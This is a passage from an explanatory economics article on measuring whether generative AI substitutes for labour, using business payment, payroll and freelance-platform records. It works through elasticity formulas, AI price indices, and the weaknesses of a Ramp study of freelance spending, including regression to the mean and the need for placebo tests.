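# Measuring whether AI replaces labour: evidence from payment, payroll and freelance-platform records

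## What substitution means and what the records contain

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and similar material on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, firms have bought more and more of it, and economists have tried to find out whether it replaces people those firms would otherwise have paid. Published employment totals are poor evidence of this because interest rates, trade policy and much else also affect them. Much of the research therefore uses microdata, meaning records of individual firms, workers, payments or job posts. Most of these records come from companies that process business payments or run payrolls, and from freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients hire people for separate jobs.

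In *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that demand on freelance platforms fell by 20–50% for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation, while effects in Denmark were below 1%. Both findings may well be right, although they can look contradictory, because they concern different quantities.

### Tasks, labour demand and total employment

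Substitution, in the strict sense, means using AI in place of human labour to produce a given output. A firm substitutes AI for labour if it used to pay a translator for a product manual and now has a model translate the same manual. This doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people the firm employs, because the translator may turn to other work, or cheap translation may lead the firm to sell in more countries and hire. Employment across the economy may also change differently from employment at that firm, because workers who leave can find jobs elsewhere and firms that don't use AI may shrink when their rivals adopt it.

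Substitution is already common for individual tasks. Ipsos (2026) polled employed AI users in March 2026, and 20% said AI now handles tasks they used to do themselves, while 15% said they had taken on new responsibilities because of AI. The research group Epoch AI (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed US adults that July and also found that tasks were moving to AI, but cautioned that this does not necessarily displace the worker.

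*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measures all of these levels in one dataset, built from about 58 million LinkedIn profiles of people at publicly traded US firms. An occupation's share of a firm's employment fell by about 14% for each one-standard-deviation increase in the average overlap between its tasks and the AI the firm used. With that average held fixed, the share rose by about 8% for each one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated the overlap was in a few tasks, because workers shifted their effort to the other tasks. Firms that used AI also grew faster. These effects largely offset one another, so the net effect on firms' demand for labour was small. Food preparation jobs lost some of their share of total employment, although AI hardly overlapped with their tasks, because their employers did not use AI and grew more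 slowly than the firms that did. The data stop in 2023, so the study mostly covers older machine learning and the magnitudes may not carry over to generative AI, but it does show that strong task-level substitution can occur with almost no change in headcount.

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), who works at Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for US businesses, found that firms were replacing freelance work with AI. The paper adds that total demand for labour could still rise, for instance if firms hire more people to run the AI than the number of freelancers they drop.

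### When cheaper AI lowers a firm's demand for labour

A standard result in labour economics makes the firm-level question precise. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, derived it for a firm that uses labour and capital. Put AI in capital's place and the result needs three numbers:

- $s_A$, AI's share of the firm's total costs
- $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution: the percentage by which the ratio of AI to labour rises when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, at the same output
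- $\varepsilon$, the elasticity of product demand: the percentage by which sales rise when the product's price falls by 1%

Suppose AI becomes 1% cheaper. If output stays the same, the ratio of AI to labour rises by $\sigma$ percent, and the labour given up (weighted by labour's cost share) has to match the AI added (weighted by AI's cost share). Solving those two conditions gives a fall in labour of $s_A\sigma$ percent. That is the substitution part. But output does not stay the same. The cost of making each unit falls by $s_A$ percent, competition pushes the product's price down by as much, sales grow by $s_A\varepsilon$ percent, and the firm needs that much more of everything, labour included. This second part is the scale effect. Together they give the response of labour demand $L$ to the price of AI, $p_A$:

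$$\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln p_A} = s_A(\sigma - \varepsilon)$$

A positive value means that cheaper AI lowers demand for labour.

If the price of AI falls by 10% for a firm with $s_A = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 2$, substitution reduces its labour demand by about 4%. If customers barely respond to price, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the scale effect adds back about 1%, and labour demand falls by about 3% overall. If they respond strongly, with $\varepsilon = 3$, the scale effect adds about 6%, and labour demand rises by about 2%. The two cases differ only in how customers respond to price. The technology and the number of tasks AI takes over per unit of output are the same in both.

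The formula assumes constant returns to scale, wages that do not react, and cost savings that reach the customer. A firm that keeps the savings as profit gets no scale effect, so its labour demand falls by 4% whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The right value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on how much of the economy is being studied. A single firm that cuts its price can take sales from rivals, so its $\varepsilon$ may be larger than that of a whole industry, which can grow only by selling more in total. For an entire economy at full employment, Hamermesh drops the scale effect and keeps the constant-output term, $s_A\sigma$. This term measures a shift in labour demand, which changes wages rather than employment if the supply of workers is fixed.

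The example's cost share of 0.2 keeps the arithmetic easy but is far above what most firms have. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of US executives. Spending on AI, including software, hardware, training and IT support, averaged $1,358 per employee in 2025, and firms expected $2,068 in 2026. More than half expected to spend $200 or less. If an employee costs an illustrative $100,000 a year, $2,068 is a cost share of about 2%, and the 3% cut in the example shrinks to 0.3%.

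Spending varies widely around the average, though. Among firms that pay for AI, the median was $15.70 per employee per month in September 2026 (Ramp, 2026). In the top 1% of those firms, the median was $9,567.53, or roughly $115,000 a year, which is as much as many salaries. AI's cost share in that group is around a half, and if AI is greatly changing any firms' demand for labour, it is probably theirs. The formula also holds only for small changes, because a severalfold fall in AI's price changes the cost share itself. A firm that buys no AI today has a cost share of zero, so the formula predicts no response even if the firm is about to start buying it.

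### Dollars are not quantities

Labour and AI enter the formula as amounts of work. Payment records contain dollars, and the two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose $\sigma$ is the same whatever mix of inputs the firm uses, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution. A firm that minimises its costs then chooses quantities of AI, $A$, and labour, $L$, so that

$$\frac{A}{L} = k\left(\frac{w}{p_A}\right)^{\sigma}$$

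where $w$ is the wage and $k$ stands for the state of the technology. Multiplying both sides by $p_A/w$ turns quantities into dollars:

$$\frac{p_A A}{wL} = k\left(\frac{w}{p_A}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

The exponent is now $\sigma - 1$, so after a fall in AI's price, spending on AI rises relative to spending on labour only if $\sigma$ is above 1. For a 10% fall:

| Elasticity of substitution | AI used per unit of labour | AI spending per dollar of labour spending |
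|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 5% | down 5% |
| 1 | up 11% | unchanged |
| 2 | up 23% | up 11% |

The firm uses more AI per unit of labour in every row, yet in the first row its AI bill shrinks relative to its wage bill. AI's rising share of company budgets would show that $\sigma$ exceeds 1 only if nothing but the price had changed. But $k$ changed too, since models gained abilities that nobody could have bought in 2022 and firms learned how to use them. Ratios of dollars also don't show how much work the money bought. Stevens estimates that the most exposed firms added three cents of AI spending for each dollar they withdrew from freelance platforms, but the three cents may have bought the same amount of work or much less.

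Most payment records lack the data needed to separate price from volume. AI companies meter usage in tokens, which are short chunks of text, and some of Ramp's customers let it import their token counts along with their bills. Between the week ending September 25, 2026 and the week ending October 23, Ramp recorded an 8.9% rise in spending on tokens and a 37.1% rise in the number of tokens used, which implies that the average price fell by about 21%. Ramp's own blended price for OpenAI and Anthropic fell further, by 26.8%. Card statements alone would have shown only the rise in spending. Token counts don't measure how much work was done either, because a token from a better model may accomplish more. A blended price also falls when customers switch to weaker models.

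How fast AI is getting cheaper depends heavily on whether one tracks the price of the same models or the average price customers pay. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and from Microsoft's cloud service. By late 2025, the price of the best models of 2023 had dropped about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token had hardly moved because they kept upgrading.

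*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies token prices by the number of tokens each model needs to complete a standard test. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models are larger and reason at greater length.

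Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly from January 2025 to July 2026. Tracking each model's own list price gives a fall of 7% a year. Adjusted for capability, prices fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), entirely because more capable models arrived at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. The adjusted index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, so this is more a gap in the data than evidence of stable prices.

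These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, whereas Zhu averages over everything on sale. A firm that keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model may see its costs fall sharply, while one that always buys its supplier's latest model may save nothing per token but get better work. This is a serious obstacle to estimating $\sigma$, because the equation needs a quality-adjusted price, as Gundlach and colleagues note, and the candidates range from a 7% to a 90% fall per year.

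Falling prices are another reason to expect AI bills to understate AI use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that demand for tokens has a short-run price elasticity just above one. At that elasticity, a 10% price cut raises token use by slightly more than 10%, so total spending stays almost flat. They treat the estimate as preliminary, and it describes day-to-day choices between suppliers of the same model, not what a firm does after it has had a year to reorganise.

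Much AI use involves no identifiable payment. In the Ipsos poll, half of those who use AI for work relied entirely on free access or a personal subscription, and a third used a service their employer provided. Among users of Microsoft's Copilot, 61% reached it inside products such as Word, Excel or Teams, where its cost may be part of a larger software bill. Ramp (2025) acknowledged the same problem with Google's Gemini, which many businesses get at no extra charge with Google's office software.

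### What each kind of record contains

A payment record has a vendor, an amount and a date. Ramp records both card purchases and bills that firms pay by bank transfer, and the transfers made up 66% of the spending in the data that Stevens used. Classifying a payment as AI or freelance work takes a further step. Stevens matched payments to a list of merchants and counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as AI providers, because spending on AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta was too hard to separate from spending on their other products. Ramp's monthly index instead uses the text of receipts and invoices. In both cases, the records don't show what a firm produced with the AI or how much work it got from a freelancer. They also don't show what the AI was used for, so a software company that builds a model into its product looks the same as one that uses the model to write marketing copy.

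Ramp's customers are not typical of US firms, either. Ramp reports that 55.9% of the US businesses on its platform paid for AI in September 2026, up 12.1 points from about 44% a year earlier. In the Census Bureau's nationally representative survey, 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Ramp argues that surveys miss some adoption because questions are unclear or the technology changes too quickly, which may explain part of the gap. But payment records miss free use, which should make Ramp's figure lower than the survey's, so a large part of the gap probably comes from the kind of firm that signs up with Ramp.

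Payroll files are better than payment records at showing who works for whom, in what job, at what pay and at what age. A big processor such as ADP covers enough people to follow narrow groups like 22- to 25-year-olds in a single occupation, which the government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, is too small to do. Payroll files usually don't show whether the employer or the worker uses AI, so researchers have to get that information elsewhere, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did for their August 2026 estimate of a 19% employment gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers. Payroll files also cover only employees, so if a firm replaces an employee with a contractor, the job disappears from the file just as it would if the firm had replaced the employee with AI.

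Freelance platforms record the work itself in more detail, including the client's job post, the bids, the contract and its price, and often the freelancer's history and ratings. A researcher can watch demand for translation fall week by week. But the records don't show what happens off the site. A client who stops posting may have turned to AI, hired someone permanently, moved to another platform or dropped the project, and a freelancer who stops bidding may be out of work or may have found better clients directly. Platform studies have mostly followed posts and freelancers without observing the client's other spending, which Stevens set out to capture with payment records.

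Studies can therefore disagree solely because they use different records. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, points out that datasets used in research on firms' AI differ in whether they capture firms that build AI or firms that use it, and in whether they capture work done in-house or bought from suppliers, and that the choice of dataset can change the conclusion.

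### Comparing an exposed group with an unexposed one

We can't observe in these records what would have happened without ChatGPT. Most studies estimate this using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period.

Imagine a payroll file with 1,000 copywriters and 1,000 electricians in October 2022. Two years later it has 850 copywriters and 1,050 electricians. Copywriters are down 15% and electricians up 5%, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of 20 percentage points. In a regression the same calculation looks like this:

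$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \delta\,(\text{exposed}_i \times \text{after}_t) + e_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is employment (or its logarithm) in occupation $i$ at time $t$, $\alpha_i$ absorbs permanent differences between occupations, $\gamma_t$ absorbs changes common to all occupations at time $t$, $e_{it}$ is noise, and $\delta$ is the estimate. "Exposed" can be a yes-or-no variable or a matter of degree.

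Reading $\delta$ as the effect of AI requires parallel trends, the assumption that without AI, copywriters would also have grown by 5%. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together beforehand. If copywriters had already dropped from 1,100 to 1,000 in the two years before ChatGPT while electricians held steady, that pre-trend of about 9% could account for nearly half of the 20 points. Stevens reports a possible problem of this sort. The firms most exposed to AI already had unusually high freelance spending in late 2021, before the event under study, although the later drop was much larger and lasted.

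The comparison group also has to be unaffected by AI. Suppose the 50 additional electricians are all former copywriters who retrained because of AI. Then AI raised employment in the comparison group, which economists call a spillover, and the correct estimate of the loss for copywriters is 15%, not 20%.

The example assumes that copywriters are exposed to AI and electricians are not. Real studies use an exposure score, which rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or is seen doing. Some scores are based on ratings by people or by language models. Hampole and colleagues used a language model to extract about a million descriptions of AI uses from résumés, and a second program to compare each description with some 20,000 job tasks in the US Department of Labor's occupational database. They counted a task as exposed to an AI use if the similarity between the two texts was in the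 top 5% of all pairs. One bank employee's résumé mentioned models for assessing credit risk, and the closest match was a task that credit analysts perform.

That method at least starts from AI that a particular employer was using. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, most scores measure whether automating a task is feasible and leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether anyone does it. A review of the labour-market evidence from Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much their workers use it. A study that joins such a score to payroll files gives every copywriter the same rating, including those whose employers have never paid for AI, so it compares high-scoring occupations with low-scoring ones rather than AI users with non-users. The Brookings review lists other ways in which occupations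 differ, including pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers, any of which could create a gap between the two groups even if AI had no effect.

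## Business payment records: firms that stop buying freelance work

An exposure score doesn't show whether a firm pays for AI. Stevens instead measures what each firm paid freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, and what it paid OpenAI and Anthropic, in each quarter from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The payments are card purchases and bills that went through Ramp.

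Freelance work is a sensible place to look for early substitution. As Ramp's *AI's first substitution* (February 2026) points out, a client can let a contract lapse without paying severance, and the jobs are usually self-contained tasks, such as designing a logo or writing a blog post, that need little knowledge of the company. For the same reasons, a large effect on freelancers would not imply a similar effect on employees.

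### How Stevens compared firms

The sample included firms that bought from a freelance platform in both the first and second quarters of 2022. Stevens measured each firm's exposure as the share of its second-quarter spending that went to freelance platforms, then sorted the firms into quartiles. This measure shows how much firms had relied on freelancers, but not how replaceable those freelancers were, because the records don't show whether a payment to Upwork bought a translation, which AI does well, or a month of bookkeeping.

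The regression is a difference-in-differences with an effect for every firm and every quarter, which economists call two-way fixed effects. In outline:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \sum_{q=2}^{4} \beta_{qt}\,\mathbf{1}[i \in q] + e_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the share of firm $i$'s spending in quarter $t$ that went to freelance platforms or, in a second regression, to AI providers. The firm effects $\alpha_i$, the quarter effects $\gamma_t$ and the noise $e_{it}$ work as in the earlier comparison of copywriters and electricians. $\mathbf{1}[i \in q]$ equals one if the firm belongs to exposure quartile $q$. The main coefficient, $\beta_{4t}$, measures how much the most exposed quartile's spending share had changed by quarter $t$ relative to the least exposed quartile's.

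Stevens treats the release of ChatGPT as the event and dates it to October 2022, but OpenAI released it on November 30. The error matters little in quarterly data because both dates fall in the same quarter, although the first "after" quarter contains only one month of ChatGPT. Image generators may be a bigger problem for the baseline. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* dates the launch of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney to early 2022, so some clients may already have been replacing illustrators in the quarters Stevens uses to define normal behaviour.

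### What happened to the two kinds of spending

Freelance platforms' share of the firms' spending fell from 0.66% in the fourth quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of the firms that had been buying freelance work in early 2022 were spending nothing on it. The firms that had relied most on freelancers also adopted AI sooner and spent more on it. These differences grew gradually, and by the end of the period AI's share of spending had risen by 0.8 percentage points more in the quartile of firms most reliant on freelancers than in the least reliant quartile.

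AI's share rose by 2.85 points while freelancing's fell by 0.52, so even if every dollar withdrawn from the platforms had gone to AI, it would have covered less than a fifth of the new AI spending. Most of that spending had some other purpose, such as building models into the firm's own software. Firms may still have replaced some freelance work with AI, but a fall in one share alongside a rise in the other is weak evidence that they did.

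A firm's freelance share can also fall without freelancers losing any work. Suppose a young company spends $3,000 of its $10,000 quarterly budget on freelancers. Two years later its budget has doubled and it still spends $3,000 on them, so the share has dropped from 30% to 15%. For a company that starts at 1% and grows in the same way, the share drops by only half a percentage point. Growth common to all firms therefore produces a much larger fall in the high-exposure group, and the firm and quarter effects don't remove this difference. Moving more bills to Ramp has the same result, because the total includes only what Ramp processes.

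Growth in total spending is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since spending would have had to rise almost fivefold to lower the share from 0.66% to 0.14%. It could still explain a good part of the decline, and running the regression on dollars instead of shares would show how much.

### What three cents on the dollar measures

Stevens combines the two regressions into the paper's best-known number: among the most exposed firms, each $1 decline in freelance spending went with about $0.03 of additional AI spending. The calculation divides one relative change by the other:

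$$R = \frac{\text{extra rise in AI's share}}{\text{extra fall in freelancing's share}}$$

"Extra" means in excess of the change at the least exposed firms. Both shares have the same total underneath, so dividing one by the other gives cents per dollar. With a 0.8-point rise on top, the ratio depends entirely on the size of the fall:

| Extra fall in freelance share | AI spending per $1 of lost freelance spending | Freelance dollars lost per AI dollar |
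|---|---|---|
| 15 points | $0.05 | 19 |
| 20 points | $0.04 | 25 |
| 26.7 points | $0.03 | 33 |

Three cents thus implies a fall of around 27 points. Ramp describes the result as "roughly 25x cost savings", which would mean four cents. Rounding doesn't explain this small mismatch, because any figure that rounds to three cents gives a multiple above 28.

A fall of 27 points is also hard to reconcile with the sample's overall freelance share of 0.66%, because a firm can only cut its share by that much if it started at 27% or more. The figures can both be right if the 0.66% is a share of all firms' combined spending and the firms in the top quartile spend very little through Ramp. For example, if ten firms each spend $20,000, 30% of it on freelancers, and one firm spends $10 million, $5,000 of it on freelancers, their combined share is 0.64%. The three-cent figure would then describe small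 accounts, where a single project can take up much of a quarter's spending, and it may not hold for the firms that account for most of the money.

At firms with middling exposure, the ratio of new AI spending to lost freelance spending was $0.30, ten times as high. There may be no single true ratio, since it can vary tenfold even when every firm pays the same for AI, although Ramp suggests that the true number is probably somewhere between the two. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) puts the typical price of an entry-level AI subscription at $20 to $30 a month. A firm that takes out a $30 subscription has a ratio of $0.03 if it stops spending $1,000 a month on freelancers, and $0.30 if it stops spending $100. The difference comes from how much the firm used to spend on freelancers, and Stevens sorted firms by a similar measure.

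Reading the ratio as a cost saving also assumes that the AI did the work the freelancers used to do and that the firm paid for nothing else. The most obvious omission is staff time. Suppose a freelancer charged $500 for an article. The firm now pays $15 for AI, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends three hours prompting, checking and editing. The article costs $195, so the saving is about 2.6 to 1, far below 33 to 1. (Counting the staff time spent briefing the freelancer would raise the ratio a little.) Engineers who connect a model to the firm's systems also add to the cost, as do other AI vendors. JPMorganChase identified more than 500 AI tools in its customers' payments, and found that over a quarter of the small businesses paying for AI in 2025 paid for at least two services.

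The denominator, the fall in spending on freelance platforms, may include work that AI didn't replace, because a firm may have dropped the work, given it to an employee or started paying the same freelancer directly. If AI took over only $10 of every $100 that left the platforms, the $3 of AI spending replaced $10 of work, and the ratio is 30 cents of AI spending per dollar of work replaced. But some of the additional AI spending surely went on things no freelancer ever did, and removing it would lower the ratio.

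### Regression to the mean

More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in 2022 later bought none, but some would have stopped regardless of AI because of how the sample was selected. This weakens what looks like the clearest evidence in the paper.

Units selected for an unusually high value tend to have a lower one later, an effect called regression to the mean. Many firms hire freelancers only occasionally, perhaps for a new website this spring and a product video next year. If a sample includes only firms that bought freelance work in two particular consecutive quarters, many of these occasional buyers will be in it because they were buying more than usual, and their spending will later fall back to its normal level.

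In an extreme case, if every firm always had a 50% chance of buying freelance work in any given quarter, 25% of firms would buy in both the first and second quarters of 2022 and enter the sample. All the sampled firms would be buyers in those two quarters because that is how they were selected. In any later quarter, about half would buy nothing, even though AI had played no part and none had given up freelancers. Ramp writes that more than half of the businesses "have stopped entirely", but a firm that buys nothing in one quarter may only be between projects.

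Real firms probably have more stable habits than that. Suppose instead that half of all firms buy in 90% of quarters and the other half in 30%. The chance of buying in two given quarters is 0.81 for a frequent buyer and 0.09 for an occasional one, so frequent buyers make up nine-tenths of the sample. The share at zero in a later quarter is then

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.16$$

or 16%. Depending on how regularly firms buy, then, selection could account for nearly all of the observed zeros or for under a third of them.

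Ordinary turnover adds to this because the sample can only lose buyers. A firm that started using Upwork in 2023 isn't in it. If 5.6% of the remaining buyers stopped using freelance platforms each quarter for reasons unrelated to AI, half would be gone after the 12 quarters from mid-2022 to mid-2025.

Comparing exposure groups doesn't solve the problem, since Stevens formed the groups from one of the same two quarters. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the variation in freelance shares that reflects lasting differences between firms, with the remainder being chance variation from one quarter to the next. A group's expected later share then lies a fraction $\rho$ of the way from the overall average to its baseline share. Measured from the baseline quarter, the expected difference-in-differences with no effect of AI is

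$$-(1-\rho)(\bar{s}_{\text{high}} - \bar{s}_{\text{low}})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is each group's baseline share. If the top group starts at 31%, the bottom group at 1% and $\rho$ is 0.6, the top group appears to lose 12 points relative to the bottom one. Firm effects absorb the lasting differences, but the chance part of the baseline quarter remains in the estimate. And if the top group does consist of small accounts, $\rho$ is probably low, because one invoice can move their shares a great deal.

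The most exposed firms' high freelance spending in late 2021 fits regression to the mean fairly well. Projects often run over several quarters, so firms picked for heavy buying in early 2022 should also have bought heavily just before. The headline fall from 0.66% starts in that same busy quarter. Regression to the mean could also explain why the later drop lasted, because firms that return to their normal level stay there. The gradual pace of the decline fits Stevens's AI explanation better than quarter-to-quarter noise, which should disappear almost at once, whereas the effect of AI should grow as the models improve. But turnover is also gradual, so it could produce a similar decline.

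### A placebo test

Repeating the procedure for a period when AI could not have mattered would settle this. A researcher would pick firms that bought freelance work in two consecutive earlier quarters, rank them by their freelance share in the second, and follow them for as long as Stevens followed the 2022 buyers. Any decline in this placebo group would come from selection and turnover, so only the extra decline in the 2022 group could be due to AI. If 52% of the 2022 buyers and 45% of the placebo group were spending nothing on freelancers after three years, AI would explain about 7 percentage points, barring other changes between the two periods.

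Stevens's data allow a short placebo test. Firms that bought freelance work in the third and fourth quarters of 2021 could form the placebo group and be followed for the three quarters before the one in which ChatGPT came out. Their results could be compared with the 2022 group's first three quarters after selection. This would detect a quick return to normal but not slow turnover.

A full-length test needs older records, which JPMorganChase may have. It tracked the payments of 4.6 million small firms from 2019 through 2025. If the bank can identify payments to Upwork and Fiverr as it did payments to AI companies, it could select firms that bought in the first two quarters of 2019 and follow them for the next 13 quarters, to the third quarter of 2022. This period is as long as Stevens's window and ends just before ChatGPT's release. However, it includes the pandemic, which may have pushed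 firms towards remote freelancers. That would make the placebo decline too small and the remaining effect of AI too large. A simpler check is to drop the selection rule and plot freelance spending by all firms that stayed on Ramp throughout, including new buyers.

### Why heavy users of freelancers bought more AI

Regression to the mean in freelance spending can't cause firms to spend on AI, so it doesn't explain the 0.8-point difference in AI's share. Substitution could explain it, but firms that hire designers and programmers online may also tend to try new software early. JPMorganChase found the highest AI adoption in industries such as information and professional services, where online freelancers are probably common too. Fast growth could also explain both the fall in freelance spending and the rise in AI spending. A start-up that raises money may hire its first full-time designer,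 stop using Fiverr and begin building a product on OpenAI's models, all in one year. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), a later study of headcount at Ramp's customers, found that firms that adopt AI were already larger, more technical and faster-growing.

Comparing firms within each exposure group would help. If AI is replacing freelancers, firms that buy AI should cut freelance spending after the purchase, and by more than firms with the same starting share that don't buy it. The comparison would still not explain why only some firms bought AI.

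Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, avoided this problem when they studied how 5,414 multinational firms adopted GitHub Copilot, an assistant that helps programmers write code. Firms review their software purchases on cycles fixed in advance, so the date of a review can bring forward or delay adoption for reasons unrelated to hiring plans. Among firms that adopted because of a review, Copilot reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29% after one year, with no effect on departures or total technical headcount. Early adopters had been hiring more than other firms before the launch, so a simple comparison of buyers with non-buyers would have confused that difference with Copilot's effect. Stevens could not use similar differences in timing, because ChatGPT became available to every firm on the same day.

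### Payment data from banks and accounting software

Other companies that handle business payments have published figures on AI, mostly on who pays for it and how much. By the end of 2025, 17.7% of the small businesses in JPMorganChase's data had ever paid for an AI service. Intuit QuickBooks' *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026), which uses payment records from firms on Intuit's accounting software, found that 12% of its US businesses had paid for a standalone AI tool at least once between 2021 and 2025. Ramp's customers look unusual by comparison, with a much higher adoption rate. Surveys had already suggested that this rate is due in large part to the kind of firm that signs up for Ramp, and these payment records are consistent with that explanation without relying on self-reports.

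Most small firms that paid for AI in July 2026 spent no more than $50 on it that month, according to Chase's business card data (Chase, 2026). A firm spending that little could have replaced a freelancer with AI, but its AI bill might barely show up in a regression on spending shares.

Free use of AI is even harder to account for because it leaves no payment record. In an Intuit QuickBooks survey, 77% of small and midsize US businesses reported using AI regularly in January 2026. The survey covers different firms from the payment records and counts AI features inside other software, so free chatbots explain only part of the gap between 77% and 12%, though probably much of it. A firm that writes its own advertisements with a free chatbot instead of hiring a copywriter has substituted AI for labour without paying any vendor. In Stevens's data, it looks the same as a firm that lost interest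 in advertising, because both stopped buying freelance work and bought no AI, and this biases the results against finding substitution.

Median monthly spending on AI among JPMorganChase's paying business customers fell from about $80 in 2022 to about $30 in 2025, probably because many new customers chose cheap plans. Firms that had first paid in 2019 raised their spending from roughly $50 to $90 a month over six years. Stevens's sample avoids this composition effect by following the same buyers, but it leaves out every firm that started buying freelance work after early 2022.

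### Freelance spending outside the 2022 sample

Those later buyers may matter a lot. In mid-2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, Ramp's *How companies are turning to AI in a changing job market* reported that spending on Upwork and Fiverr was rising. It rose 20% in one quarter among customers with fewer than 25 employees and 9% among those with 25 to 99. Larger firms' spending slipped that quarter after two quarters of growth, and spending on Upwork was up 12% over the year. The quarterly figures cover customers active in both quarters, whether or not they had bought freelance work in 2022, and they measure dollars rather than shares of a budget. This rise could therefore coexist with the fall in Stevens's sample if new buyers were replacing old ones who left, or if total budgets were growing faster than freelance spending. In either case, Stevens's decline would overstate AI's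 effect on freelancers' total income from Ramp's customers.

Stevens works at Ramp, which sells software that helps companies control their spending. A finding that AI does a freelancer's job at a small fraction of the price is good publicity for Ramp, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis without its customers' records, so a replication would be useful. Ramp's commercial interest is only a weak reason to doubt the data, because the company itself published the less convenient 2024 figures.

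The platforms have the opposite interest, and their accounts show no collapse. Upwork (2025) reports that clients spent $1,018 million on its site in the third quarter of 2025, 1.9% more than a year earlier, and that spending over the first nine months was almost flat. Its revenue has grown faster, from $156.9 million in the second quarter of 2022 (Upwork, *Q2 2022 Shareholder Letter*, 2022) to $201.7 million in the third quarter of 2025. But revenue is a poor measure of how much work freelancers get, because it also rises when the company charges more or sells more advertising.

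But the number of clients is falling. Upwork had 794,000 active clients in September 2025, 7% fewer than a year before, and Upwork (2026) reports 763,000 for June 2026. Fiverr lost 11.7% of its active buyers in the year to September 2025, while its marketplace revenue fell by only 2% (Fiverr, 2025). Both platforms have fewer clients, who spend more on average. This is roughly what we would expect if AI were taking over small, simple jobs, whose buyers then have no reason to come back, while larger projects still go to people. It fits much less well with the idea that businesses in general have cut freelance spending on anything like the scale of the four-fifths drop in share that Stevens found.

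## Payment records linked to headcount: firms that buy AI

Freelance spending is a poor guide to how many people a firm employs, so Kharazian and colleagues matched Ramp's payment records to headcounts from Revelio Labs, a company that reconstructs firms' workforces from public online profiles. Firms that spent heavily on AI for their size went on to employ about 10% more people than comparable firms that had not yet started paying for it. If AI caused this, the scale effect outweighs substitution at those firms. But firms may also buy AI when they are about to grow for other reasons, and the main difficulty in interpreting the study is telling these two explanations apart. Two of the researchers work at Ramp and the third at Revelio.

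### How the study defines adoption

The data cover 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm enters the sample after spending at least $5,000 a month through Ramp for six months in a row, and it counts only in months when it has at least five employees. AI spending here covers more than the two providers Stevens counted, including coding agents, image generators and rented graphics processors.

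A firm adopts AI in the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on it, a rule that leaves out one-off experiments by single employees. The authors then measure how intensively it adopts:

$$\text{intensity}_i = \frac{AI_{i,g} + AI_{i,g+1} + AI_{i,g+2}}{3 \times \text{headcount}_{i,g-1}}$$

Here $g$ is the month of adoption and $AI_{i,t}$ is firm $i$'s AI spending in month $t$. The top third of adopters form the high-intensity group and the rest form the low-intensity group.

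| | Never adopted | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 103.9 | 193.4 | 26.7 |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |

"High intensity" is a relative term, since the average of $33.67 per employee would buy little more than one chatbot subscription each. Most of the high-intensity firms are small, pay well and were already growing quickly.

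### Comparing early adopters with later ones

Venture capital funds had backed 34% of the adopters and 9.5% of the firms that never adopted. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that, among US public companies, those that buy ChatGPT Enterprise also tend to be larger, more valuable and more research-intensive. Because of this selection, a comparison of adopters with never-adopters would count growth that such firms were going to have anyway as an effect of AI.

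Kharazian and colleagues instead compare adopters with firms in the same intensity group that adopted later, using an estimator that the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021. For firms that adopt in month $g$, the effect in a later month $t$ is

$$ATT(g,t) = E\left[\,Y_t(g) - Y_t(0) \mid G = g\,\right]$$

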